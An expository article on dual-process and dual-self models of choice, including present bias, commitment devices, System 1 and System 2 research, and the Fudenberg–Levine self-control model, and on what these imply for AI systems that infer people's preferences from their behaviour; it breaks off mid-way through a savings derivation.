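# Dual-process models of decision-making and the inference of human preferences by AI systems

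## What people choose and what they want

Dual-process models of decision-making describe a person's choices as the result of two kinds of mental processing acting together. In psychology, System 1 is fast and automatic, while System 2 is slow and effortful. In most formal models, System 1 also responds to immediate reward and System 2 weighs long-run consequences. Economists use a related model, the dual-self model, in which a long-run self steers a short-run self and loses some utility by doing so. Researchers developed these models to explain lapses of self-control, such as overeating or putting off work, and the habit of making plans and then dropping them. More recently, computer scientists have used them to study what an AI system may conclude from a person's behaviour about what that person wants.

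In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) introduce a problem with online platforms through the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, almost without noticing. The host must decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping, even while eating, that the host will move the bowl. The host could probably refill a bowl of salad without hesitation, but can't tell from an empty bowl of crisps whether the guest wants more.

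The case goes back to a real dinner that the economist Richard Thaler gave for fellow graduate students, which he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Evolution of Behavioral Economics* (2017). According to the text that his business school, Chicago Booth, published, he put out a large bowl of cashews, the group quickly ate half of it, and he took the rest away to the pantry. Everyone thanked him, and then the economists began to wonder why. Standard theory holds that an extra option can't make people worse off, since they can turn it down, yet the guests were glad to have lost one.

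### Utility, reward and revealed preference

Economists start from a ranking of the options a person might face. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. If only the order matters, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking as well as 300, 20 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences warns against confusing this sense of utility with the older idea of utility as pleasure. A person can rank a dental appointment above an afternoon in bed even if the afternoon would be more pleasant.

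The counterpart in AI research is the reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for an agent. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, treats the two terms as interchangeable. But a reward function carries more information than a ranking, because an agent that plans ahead adds up rewards over time, and a sum makes sense only if the sizes of the numbers matter, not only their order.

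Nobody can observe a utility function directly, so the revealed preference approach assumes that what a person chooses shows what the person wants. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to be able to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. The method requires choices to be consistent. Someone who takes X when Y is also available should not take Y and reject X from any other menu that contains both.

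Consistency is a poor test for inner conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were also an orange. Her choices break the consistency rule, but she feels no conflict; she just doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit. The guest who eats crisps every time a bowl appears is conflicted but consistent, so an observer who checks only for consistency will miss the conflict. Other evidence can reveal it, such as the guest's relief when the bowl goes away.

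How much that relief matters depends on how one defines a preference. Some economists hold that preferences are only patterns in choice. For them, it makes little sense to say that the guest ate crisps without wanting them, though they could count a request to remove the bowl as another choice, between two situations. Others, whom the encyclopedia labels mentalists, take preferences to be states of mind that can help to cause a choice. Most of the work on dual-process models and AI leans towards the mentalist view, because it makes sense only if what people want can differ from what they choose.

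### Exponential discounting

Crisps give pleasure now and regret later, so an account of the guest's choice needs a rule for weighing one time against another. The standard rule comes from a five-page article that Samuelson published in 1937. Write u₀ for the utility a person gets today, u₁ for tomorrow's, and so on. The person then acts to maximise

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

The discount factor δ, usually a little below 1, is the weight on a reward one period later. Each further period of delay multiplies the weight by δ again, so economists call the rule exponential discounting.

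Under this rule, a person does not switch from one reward to another merely because both have come closer. Suppose one reward is 100, t days away, and the other is 110, one day later. Their present values are 100 × δᵗ and 110 × δᵗ⁺¹. Dividing both by δᵗ leaves 100 and 110 × δ, so the choice does not depend on t. A person who prefers one of the rewards when both are a month away must also prefer it when the earlier one is available immediately. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) adds the condition that δ must stay the same from one day to the next. Someone who discounts at one constant rate on Monday and at another on Tuesday can still abandon Monday's plan.

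People do not seem to behave this way. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but also prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow. This is a preference reversal, and the studies they review report such reversals in humans and pigeons. However, those studies recorded both preferences at the same time, so it is plausible but not shown that the same people would change their choice if asked again a month later.

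Any noticeable impatience from one day to the next also counts against exponential discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine a man who cares just 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Under exponential discounting, his weight on a day one year away would be 0.99 to the power of 365, or about 0.026. He would care roughly forty times more about today than about that day, which is far more impatient than anyone is.

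### Present bias and a worked reversal

The most common repair adds a single number. Economists call it quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or the β–δ model:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

β measures present bias. If β equals 1, the formula is exponential discounting again. If β is below 1, every future outcome is discounted by the same extra factor, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), borrowed the formula from Phelps and Pollak, who had devised it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. Psychologists had been fitting smooth hyperbolas to their data, with discount rates that fall gradually as the delay grows. Economists chose the β–δ version largely because it is easier to work with. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that many in the field now think it is also closer to the psychology, since most of the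 bias is towards the present moment, but they concede that there is little direct evidence comparing the two forms.

The table sets out the choice between 100 and 110 for three people, with values as each person sees them today.

| Person | 100 now or 110 tomorrow | 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| Patient exponential (δ = 0.99) | 100 against 108.9: waits | 74.0 against 80.6: waits |
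| Impatient exponential (δ = 0.90) | 100 against 99: takes the 100 | 4.24 against 4.20: takes the 100 |
| Present-biased (β = 0.7, δ close to 1) | 100 against 77: takes the 100 | 70 against 77: waits |

Only the present-biased person's preference reverses. In the near choice, β reduces the value of the 110 but not the 100. Because β reduces both values in the distant choice, it cancels out and the person chooses the larger reward.

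Now let thirty days pass. The distant choice has become the near one, and the person who had planned to wait for 110 takes the 100. She has learned nothing new in the meantime. This is time inconsistency: planning one thing for later and choosing another when the time comes, with no new information. An everyday version comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Ask people in February whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April, and nearly everyone will choose the seven hours. On the morning of 1 April most of them would put it off. (The authors offer this as something readers will recognise, and not as an experimental result.)

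The 100 and 110 in the table are best read as units of utility. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that discounting depends on when a person enjoys or suffers something, and she may receive money at a different time from the enjoyment it buys. Someone who can freely borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate, however impatient she is.

### Commitment and self-knowledge

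A person who expects to abandon a plan can commit to it, which means removing or penalising their own future options to control a later choice. Thaler's trip to the pantry was a mild example. Peysakhovich mentions people who pay a personal trainer to get them out of bed at six in the morning, and Laibson quotes the economist Robert Strotz, who had his nine-month academic salary spread over twelve months, giving up the interest. Under exponential discounting, nobody would pay for such things for self-control, because their later self would carry out the plan anyway.

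Whether people look for commitment depends on whether they expect their preferences to change. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish two extremes. A sophisticated person knows exactly how her preferences will shift. She doesn't buy crisps because she knows she will finish any packet in the house. A naive person has the same present bias but believes that tomorrow she will act on today's plan. She keeps postponing her diet, each time expecting to start it the next day. Most people probably fall between the two, aware of the bias but inclined to underestimate it.

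Self-knowledge helps when the unpleasant part comes first, as with writing a paper, because a sophisticated person sees the consequences of delay and starts sooner. It can do harm when the pleasant part comes first. She expects to give in eventually, so holding out seems pointless, and she gives in today. A naive person may hold out longer because she overestimates her future restraint. An observer who sees someone take a reward early therefore cannot tell whether she has a strong appetite or just a low opinion of her own willpower.

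Commitment is also harder to spot than these examples suggest. Laibson pointed out that American households held 28.5 trillion dollars in domestic assets at the end of 1994, over two-thirds of it in forms they could not easily turn into cash, such as pensions and houses. He argued that such assets work as commitments. O'Donoghue and Rabin reply that illiquid assets tend to pay more, so a naive person who expects no temptation would buy them too. They raise a similar doubt about shoppers who buy snacks in small, expensive packets. These shoppers may be rationing themselves, or they may wrongly predict every week that they will not want many snacks. We think any inference from a single kind of purchase calls for the same caution.

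### Why a system that learns from behaviour needs a model of choice

Some software infers what people want from what they do. A recommender system, which selects the next video or post, records clicks and viewing time. An automated assistant records the steps a person takes. Developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. To infer wants from these records, designers have to assume some rule for how wants produce behaviour. Peysakhovich describes the usual choice, the rational-actor model, which assumes that people have stable reward functions, discount future rewards exponentially and plan optimally. Kleinberg and colleagues find a revealed-preference assumption throughout platforms' models of their users, and they argue that it can mislead even a platform whose only aim is to make users happy.

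Designers have to choose a discounting rule, as the numbers from the worked reversal show. Suppose an assistant has watched someone take 100 now over 110 tomorrow many times. If she discounts exponentially, her δ must be below 0.91 per day, and a reward a month away counts for less than 6 percent of the same reward today. A helpful assistant would then bring her rewards forward. If she is present-biased with β at 0.7, the reward a month away counts for about 70 percent, and she might be grateful for help in locking her money away. More observations of the same choice can't show which explanation is right, but choices between two future dates would help. O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend combining both kinds of choice to estimate β and δ, because credit-card borrowing mostly reflects present bias, while saving for retirement mostly reflects longer-term discounting.

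One could ask people what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested this for choices between risky options, comparing AI agents given a person's written account of their preferences with agents given the person's past choices. In principle, a written account can be as precise as one likes, while a handful of choices is usually too little to determine a preference. But the past choices worked better overall, largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. This supports learning from behaviour, though it applies less clearly to the crisps, because a choice between gambles probably involves much less temptation and the guest has no trouble putting the preference into words.

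### Describing choice and deciding whose preferences count

This subject involves a descriptive question about which model best predicts what a person will do, and a question of value about whose preferences should count when the person at the bowl and the same person the next morning disagree. A host who knew the guest's β exactly could predict what would happen to a second bowl but still not know whether to bring it out, because the prediction doesn't settle whose preferences should count.

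Economists have often used one ranking to represent both what people choose and what they want. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that they use a person's preference ranking to predict choices and then, when they turn to welfare, try to help the person move up the same ranking. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) notes that philosophers and welfare economists still frequently assume that choices are a reliable guide to preferences. Samuelson was more careful about his discounting formula. Frederick and colleagues quote him calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities, and disavowing any link between utility as he defined it and welfare.

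The shortcut fails when preferences are time-inconsistent, because the person has more than one ranking. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists have no agreed standard for choosing between them. They favour long-run utility, which means judging a person's life with β set to 1, as she would from a distance. An alternative is to call a change an improvement only if it is better from the person's point of view at every date, and they report that the two standards frequently agree. Kleinberg and colleagues take System 2's preferences to be the person's actual ones, and say openly that they have adopted this perspective. Peysakhovich counts it as an advantage of two-system models that they make it clear whether an intervention helps someone, though this holds only if System 2's utility is the person's true utility.

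## System 1 and System 2 in psychology

Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2 as having preferences of its own. The psychologists who introduced the term were trying to explain why people make the same mistakes in simple reasoning problems. Their arguments have mostly been about how people think, and much less about preferences.

### From Wason's cards to Kahneman's book

The modern distinction grew out of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 3 could. Evans and Stanovich report in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) that only about 10 percent of people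 choose these two. Most people turn over the A alone, or the A and the 3, the cards the rule mentions.

People who had chosen cards because the rule mentioned them then justified their choice by the logic of the task. In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed that one process had produced the choice and a different one had produced the explanation.

Over the next 25 years, researchers in several fields drew similar distinctions under different names, often without knowing of one another's work. In 1999 Keith Stanovich listed about a dozen such theories and called the two kinds of process System 1 and System 2, so as not to favour any one author's terms. By 2004 his list had grown to 23. In a 2000 paper, he and Richard West linked the distinction to differences between people. On many problems where most people make the same mistake, those who answer correctly tend to score higher on intelligence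 tests. Stanovich and West took this as a sign that the right answer usually requires a process that draws on limited mental capacity.

Daniel Kahneman, who had studied such errors with Amos Tversky since the early 1970s, then made the labels famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). By that time Stanovich had dropped them, as Sotala notes in *Dual Process Theory (System 1 & System 2)*. Stanovich and Evans both came to think that the word "system" misleads people into expecting exactly two mechanisms in the brain, when System 1 is a large and mixed collection. They now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Economists and computer scientists have kept the older labels, which do little harm if one remembers that System 1 is a collection. AI researchers also use them to describe an AI system's own fast and slow inference. For example, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning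 on a Spectrum*, train language models towards intuitive or analytical answers, and Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls small models that make quick decisions "System 1".

### What defines each system

Early authors described the two systems with long lists of opposites. Evans and Stanovich use only a few of these to define the systems and treat the rest as features that are often, but not always, present.

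| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once something triggers it; needs little working memory | Needs working memory; makes hypothetical thinking possible |
| Common but not essential | Fast, unconscious, associative, prone to bias | Slow, conscious, rule-based, more often correct |

Working memory is the small store in which people briefly hold and rework information, as when they multiply two numbers in their heads. Hypothetical thinking depends on it because a person who asks "what if?" has to keep an imagined situation separate from her beliefs about the real one. Stanovich calls this cognitive decoupling. System 1 processes are all autonomous, which means they run whether or not the person attends to them. A literate adult who looks at a word in her own language, for example, can't help reading it. System 1 includes inborn responses as well as skills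 that took years of practice.

Speed is a poor guide to which system produced an answer, because someone can apply a rule consciously but quickly and carelessly. Emotion is also a poor way to define the systems. Evans (2008) left it out of his own list of features, though he thought emotional processing clearly belonged with System 1. He later published a list with Stanovich that included features other theorists had proposed. That list assigns basic emotions to System 1 and complex emotions to System 2.

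Either system can produce right or wrong answers. Many readers of Kahneman conclude that System 1 makes the mistakes and System 2 corrects them, which Evans and Stanovich call perhaps the most persistent fallacy about the theory. System 1 does well where people have had plenty of practice with useful cues, and badly where the cues are unfamiliar or where others, such as advertisers and supermarket designers, arrange them for their own advantage. System 2 corrects an error only if the person knows a better procedure and bothers to apply it, and she may spend the effort defending her first answer instead.

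### Default and override

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, report that almost everyone they asked was at first inclined to say 10 cents, because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents.

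Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all explain this with a default-interventionist account. System 1 quickly produces an answer, and the person gives that answer unless System 2 intervenes to check and replace it. Intervention takes effort, so it happens only when the problem is hard or unfamiliar enough and the person cares enough. It also depends on how right the first answer feels, since people who are confident of an intuition spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) infer from this account that someone who answers 5 cents must have thought of 10 cents first and so is aware of both answers, while someone who relies on intuition alone is aware of only one.

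Other psychologists, including Steven Sloman, think both systems start at once and compete. On this parallel account, a person solving the bat-and-ball problem starts on the intuitive answer and the algebra together, and resolves the conflict if the results differ. Evans and Stanovich object that System 1 would usually finish long before System 2. The person would then either wait for the slow answer and lose the benefit of the fast one, or act before the slow answer could matter. They add that working memory is too limited for people to use it on every problem.

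### Do the features belong together?

Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that the evidence does not support a division into two systems. As Evans and Stanovich report their reasoning, two-system theories give each system a set of properties that should occur together across tasks, so an automatic process should also be fast, unconscious and effortless, but these properties often occur separately. Melnikoff and Bargh made the same criticism in 2018 in *The Mythical Number Two*.

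Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) stated the objection numerically. Six pairs of opposites, such as conscious and unconscious, allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only two of these would occur if the features were perfectly aligned.

Evans and Stanovich accept that the features attributed to each system do not always occur together. By 1990, research on reading had shown that a process can be impossible to stop and still require mental effort. However, Evans and Stanovich deny that any theorist claimed perfect alignment, and they point out that a theory of two types needs only one property that all System 2 processes have and no System 1 process has. They propose the use of working memory for hypothetical thinking.

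This answers the objection but leaves a more modest theory. If speed, emotion and error are only correlates, then a quick, emotional or bad choice is only weak evidence that System 1 produced it. The defining property concerns how much working memory the person was using, which is hard to observe from outside. This seriously limits any attempt to infer from a record of clicks or purchases which system produced each choice.

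### One process or two?

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that psychologists don't need a second kind of process. In their view, intuitive judgments follow rules, such as "choose the option you recognise", just as deliberate judgments do. If one theory of how people select and apply rules covers both, adding a second kind of process explains nothing more.

Evans and Stanovich reply that almost any process can be described by rules, so the fact that both kinds fit such a description cannot show that one mechanism produces them. They also offer evidence from experiments in which logic and belief conflict. In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. One of the arguments ran: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is invalid but has a believable conclusion,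 and 71 percent of people accepted arguments of that type. Only 56 percent accepted valid arguments with an unbelievable conclusion, such as that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. (For valid arguments with believable conclusions the figure was 89 percent, and for invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions it was 10 percent.)

In later experiments, people had to answer quickly or hold something in memory while they reasoned. Their logical accuracy fell, and their beliefs influenced their answers more. If the task had only become harder, people should have guessed more, which would have reduced the influence of both logic and belief. Evans and Stanovich conclude that time pressure and memory load impair one process but not the other.

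A defender of the single-process theory can say that people have both easy and demanding rules and fall back on the easy ones when they are short of time. Evans and Stanovich consider this reply and reject it, partly because reasoned and intuitive answers are associated with activity in different brain regions and correlate differently with intelligence. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary in the same issue, is closer to the critics and argues that the default-interventionist model is itself much like the single-process theory it is supposed to replace. It is hard to see how behavioural evidence alone would settle the matter, since both sides expect people to choose differently when they have time and attention to spare. That shared expectation may be enough for predicting choices.

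### When the right answer comes first

The default-interventionist account also specifies the order in which the two systems act. Bago and De Neys (2017) explain that, for problems designed to set intuition against logic, the standard assumption is that System 1 first produces the tempting answer and correct reasoners then use System 2 to replace it. To test this, experimenters need to know which answer people thought of first.

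The two-response design tests whether people who solve a problem correctly began with a wrong answer and corrected it. Participants see a problem and must give the first answer that comes to mind, against a short deadline, while holding something in memory, or both. This leaves little time or working memory for deliberation. They then see the same problem again and can take as long as they like before giving a final answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, where the correct answer is 5 cents and the common wrong answer is 10 cents, people who finish with 5 cents may have started with 10 cents and corrected it, as the standard view predicts, or started with 5 cents and kept it.

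*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies of this kind on the bat-and-ball problem, in which people who ended with the right answer had often given it the first time. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023), a review of this research, describes the pattern as typical of other classic problems too. Some people do reach the right answer by correcting a wrong first response, but this is less common. Correct final answers to the bat-and-ball problem are still fairly rare.

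Large studies that use only time pressure or memory load support the same conclusion. De Neys cites Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), who found that such constraints lowered average accuracy across many bias tasks from 62 to 52 percent. If correct answers depended on System 2, accuracy should have fallen much further. Some of the correct answers given under these constraints may be lucky guesses, at least in tasks with few options, but guessing can't easily explain why the same people keep their correct answers from the first stage to the last.

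Even people who give the tempting but incorrect answer to a reasoning problem seem to notice that something is wrong. De Neys uses a problem in which people win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. In the conflict version, the small tray has one red marble in 10, a 10 percent chance, and the large tray has nine in 100, a 9 percent chance. Many people prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles. In the control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so both the number of red marbles and the odds favour it. In studies of this type, people who answer the conflict version incorrectly usually take longer and feel less confident than they do on the control version, though a few experiments have failed to find the effect.

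Defenders of the standard view can answer that some participants managed to deliberate a little before the deadline. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule this out, because the theory does not say how short a deadline or how much mental load would prevent deliberation. He adds that tightening the limits usually does not change the results. Low, Butterfill and Michael reply to him in *A view from mindreading on fast- and slow thinking* that research on how people work out what others are thinking provides plenty of evidence for responses that only one of the systems can produce. So De Neys may be right about arithmetic and marbles but not about every kind of thinking.

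He also has an argument that does not depend on the experiments. If System 2 steps in when its answer conflicts with System 1's, then it must already have worked out an answer, which means that it must already be running. His solution is to place the conflict inside System 1. Suppose that a problem triggers two intuitions with strengths I₁ and I₂, each between 0 and 1. The person's uncertainty is then

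U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and she starts to deliberate when U passes some threshold. Say the threshold is 0.6. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" has 0.3, then U is 0.4, and she says 10 cents with a slight feeling of doubt. If years of school algebra have raised "5 cents" to 0.7, then U is 0.8 and she stops to think. Deliberation changes the strengths, for example by suppressing one of the intuitions, and it ends when U drops below the threshold again. The numbers here are only illustrative, and De Neys offers the formula as one possible version of the idea.

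On this model, many intuitions are deliberate conclusions that practice has made automatic. Children, for example, first work out ratios slowly and later see them at a glance. Observers should therefore be careful about dismissing quick choices as impulse. A man who once decided to eat better and now reaches for fruit out of habit is using System 1, but he is still acting on a decision he made after reflection.

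### Learning from reward and planning ahead

Researchers who build computational models of learning often describe the two systems as model-free and model-based learning. A model-free learner keeps a running estimate of how good each action has been and repeats the actions with high estimates. It doesn't need to represent why those actions worked. A model-based learner uses a model of the world to predict what each action would lead to, then chooses the one with the best expected result. Evans and Stanovich similarly contrast choices that come from simulating future consequences with choices driven by experience and association.

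A common rule for updating a model-free estimate V after a reward r is

new V = V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose that a guest has eaten crisps for years, that each bowl has been worth 10 to her, and that α is 0.2. Her estimate stands at 10. Then she develops an allergy, and every bowl is now worth −5 because of the stomach ache that follows. A planner who knows about the allergy stops at once. The model-free estimate falls only as the bad bowls come in, from 10 to 7, then to 4.6, 2.7 and 1.1, and it drops below zero after the fifth. If the alternative is worth zero, she eats five bowls that she would have been better off without.

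The classic evidence for a distinction like the one between System 1 and System 2 comes from rats. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, paired the food with illness. Moderately trained rats pressed less when they returned to the lever, as if they had considered what pressing would bring. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

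Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) devised a test for people in which a participant picks one of two options and goes to a second screen, where she can win a reward. Each option usually leads to its own screen, but on 30 percent of trials it leads to the other option's screen. Suppose she picks the left option, lands by chance on the screen that usually follows the right one, and wins. Someone who simply repeats rewarded choices will pick left again. Someone who uses a model of the task will switch to the right, since that is the more reliable way back to the winning screen. On average, people's choices mixed both patterns. Otto and colleagues (2013) added a memory task and found that people relied less on planning, as one would expect if planning needs working memory.

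The human evidence has become less clear since then. When Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) explained the task more fully, participants planned almost all the time, so some of the apparent habit in earlier studies may have come from people misunderstanding the task. Model-free learning is probably best seen as one part of System 1, which also includes inborn responses not learned from reward. System 2 also covers more than planning, since a person can use it to justify a choice without planning anything.

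### From two ways of thinking to two sets of preferences

Economists and computer scientists who model preferences often go further and give each system its own reward function. This assumes that each system judges outcomes by its own standard, which the psychology reviewed so far does not establish. Without that assumption, a person whose two systems sometimes favour different actions does not necessarily have two sets of preferences.

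Someone who answers 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem wanted the right answer and made a mistake. Her System 1 does not prefer 10 cents. The guest with the allergy is in a similar position. Model-free and model-based learning use the same rewards, 10 before the allergy and −5 after it, but they recommend different actions because the model-free estimate is out of date.

Preferences can also conflict within a single system. For example, selfishness and generosity can both be intuitive. De Neys reviews experiments in which people choose between keeping money and sharing it. In two-response experiments, people whose final choice was selfish had typically made the same choice at the first stage, and a review by Rand (2019) found that limiting deliberation raised the share of generous choices by only about 3 percentage points. Some psychologists had held that people are selfish on impulse and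 generous on reflection, and others had held the opposite, but a model that assigned one of these motives to System 1 and the other to System 2 would be mistaken.

Psychology offers some support for the extra assumption. In Stanovich's own theory, the automatic processes carry out narrow, fixed goals of their own unless a higher level of control, which holds the person's broader goals, overrides them. He and Evans also expect choices in favour of a delayed reward to require System 2, because the person has to imagine the future. System 1's choices would therefore tend to look as if only the present mattered. But a person can fail to imagine next year and still care about it, and a reminder might change her choice without changing her preferences.

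The economists' short-run and long-run selves avoid the issue because economists define them by how much each cares about the future, not by how it thinks, so experiments on working memory can neither confirm nor refute them. Better evidence would come from people who are making no mistake. If the guest stops eating as soon as someone points out how much she has had, inattention is enough to explain the empty bowl. If she knows exactly how she will feel tomorrow, wishes the bowl were gone and still reaches for another handful, the case that her preferences conflict is much stronger.

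## The dual-self model of impulse control

A guest who reaches for more crisps while wishing the bowl were gone seems to want two things at once. Dual-self models place this conflict in a single moment and assume that a person can exert self-control at some loss of utility. The β–δ model does not quite describe her, because it describes a person whose preferences change from one date to the next.

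### A planner and a series of doers

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978), a working paper that became a journal article in 1981, presented an early dual-self model. It compared a person to an organisation with one planner and a separate doer for each period of the person's life. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers but does none of the spending.

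An unrestrained first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and spend it at once, leaving nothing for later doers. The planner can prevent this with rules that limit the doer's options, such as a ban on borrowing. It can also leave the doer free to choose but make spending less attractive, for example through guilt. Unlike a rule that holds, guilt spoils the pleasure of whatever the doer still buys, so the planner should add to it only until the loss to today's doer equals the gain to later ones.

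Shefrin and Thaler noticed that firms have a similar problem. A bank owner can make a loan officer follow a credit-scoring formula, or she can let him use his judgment and try to align his interests with hers. They argued that people use the same methods to manage themselves. For many years, people saved for the holidays in Christmas clubs that paid no interest. Many students turned down subsidised 3 percent loans that they could have put in a savings account at a profit. Both choices make sense as rules that a planner imposes on a doer, although some students may have turned down the loans because they disliked paperwork.

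### The game between the two selves

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) turned this idea into a game that covers many kinds of choice besides saving. Each period has two phases. In the first, the long-run self decides how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self wants to do but lowers the utility of both selves. In the second phase, the short-run self takes the action it now likes best. Each period has a new short-run self, and the long-run self must decide again because it can't commit to a level of self-control in advance.

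The two selves have the same preferences about the current period, so if crisps taste good to one, they taste good to the other. They differ only in how they regard the future. The short-run self is completely myopic and ignores everything after the current period, while the long-run self adds up the utility of every period, discounted by δ. The long-run self therefore wants tonight's short-run self to enjoy the crisps at the party, but it also cares about tomorrow's short-run self, who will have the stomach ache.

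Games are usually harder to solve than one person's decision, but Fudenberg and Levine proved that this one reduces to a single decision. Write u(a) for the utility of an action a when the long-run self uses no self-control, and C(a) for the cost of self-control, the smallest loss of utility that will get the short-run self to choose a. (Both can depend on circumstances, such as how much money the person has.) Every equilibrium of the game then matches a solution to the following problem, and every solution matches an equilibrium:

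maximise [u(a₀) − C(a₀)] + δ[u(a₁) − C(a₁)] + δ²[u(a₂) − C(a₂)] + …

The proof relies on the short-run self playing only once and ignoring the future, which lets the long-run self predict exactly how it will respond to any amount of self-control. By choosing the amount, the long-run self in effect chooses the action, and it has no reason to use more self-control than the action requires. An equilibrium plan must have the highest total utility, because otherwise the long-run self would switch to a better one. The theorem assumes that using self-control always reduces utility and that enough of it can secure any action. The second assumption would not hold for an addict who sometimes loses control altogether, so the theorem would not apply. Having a single maximisation problem later made it easier for Peysakhovich to extend the model to planning problems.

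In the simplest version, the cost is proportional to the pleasure the person gives up now:

C(a) = ψ × [u(most tempting action) − u(a)]

Suppose the guest can eat the whole bowl or stop after a handful, and ignore discounting from one day to the next.

| | Pleasure tonight | Effect tomorrow | Total before self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bowl | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| One handful | 6 | −1 | 5 |

Stopping after a handful means giving up 4 units of pleasure tonight, so the effort of resisting subtracts 4ψ from her total. If ψ is 0.25, she stops and ends up with 4. If ψ is 1, stopping would leave her with only 1, so she eats the bowl and gets 3. In both cases she would be better off if the host had served only a handful, because she would get the full 5. Her relief when the bowl goes away therefore shows that it tempted her, but not that she would have emptied it. If ψ is 1, moving the bowl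 would help her, but talking her into stopping while it is still there would make her worse off, because the effort of resisting would outweigh the benefit of stopping.

### How this differs from present bias

The model also explains the preference reversal between 100 and 110. Suppose δ is close to 1. Someone who could have 100 now has to resist it to get 110 tomorrow, which reduces her utility by 100ψ, so she takes the 100 if ψ is above 0.1. When the choice is between 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31, neither option offers anything today, so the short-run self is indifferent and the long-run self can choose the 110 with practically no loss of utility.

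For a single choice like this, a person with self-control cost ψ behaves like a present-biased person with β = 1/(1 + ψ). A β of 0.7 corresponds to a ψ of about 0.43. The two models differ when a person has several chances to act. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin in which someone has four weeks to write a report, and writing it lowers her utility by 3 units if she does it in the first week, 5 in the second, 8 in the third and 13 in the last.

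A sophisticated present-biased person with a β of 0.5 does not write the report in the first week, because a cost of 3 now is worse than half of 5. She writes it in the second week because she knows she would otherwise leave it until the last, and half of 13 is more than 5. The equivalent dual-self person has a ψ of 1, which doubles the cost of writing the report whenever she could put it off. Her cost is 6 in the first week, 10 in the second, 16 in the third and 13 in the last, when she can no longer delay, so she writes it immediately. Unlike the present-biased person, who discounts everything that happens after today, she counts the future cost of self-control in full.

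If something stopped the present-biased person from writing the report in the second week, she would skip the third and write it in the fourth. Fudenberg and Levine regard this cycle of willing and unwilling weeks as an artificial feature of the rival model. Their own model implies that if the costs and benefits of a task never change, a person either does it at once or never does it, which some readers told them was wrong. They reply that real tasks involve chance events, such as a sunny afternoon that makes it harder to stay in and work. When they add chance to the model, people with a higher ψ wait longer on average. They knew of no experiment that could decide between the two models on this point.

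### How self-control costs reduce saving

A saver shows more precisely what ψ does. Suppose someone with wealth w saves a fraction s of it each period, spends the rest and has no other income. Her utility is the logarithm of what she spends, so doubling her spending always adds the same amount of utility. The short-run self would like to spend everything, which would give it log w. She actually gets log((1 − s)w), so with a linear cost she pays

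ψ × [log w − log((1 − s)w)] = −ψ log(1 − s)

Wealth cancels out, so the cost of self-control depends only on the share she saves. Her utility in each period, net of this cost, is (1 + ψ) log(1 − s) + log w.

If savings grow by a factor R each period, wealth after t periods is (Rs)ᵗ times her starting wealth. Adding up all periods with weights 1, δ, δ² and so on, the terms that depend on s are

(1 + ψ) log(1 − s)/(1 − δ) + δ log s/(1 − δ)²

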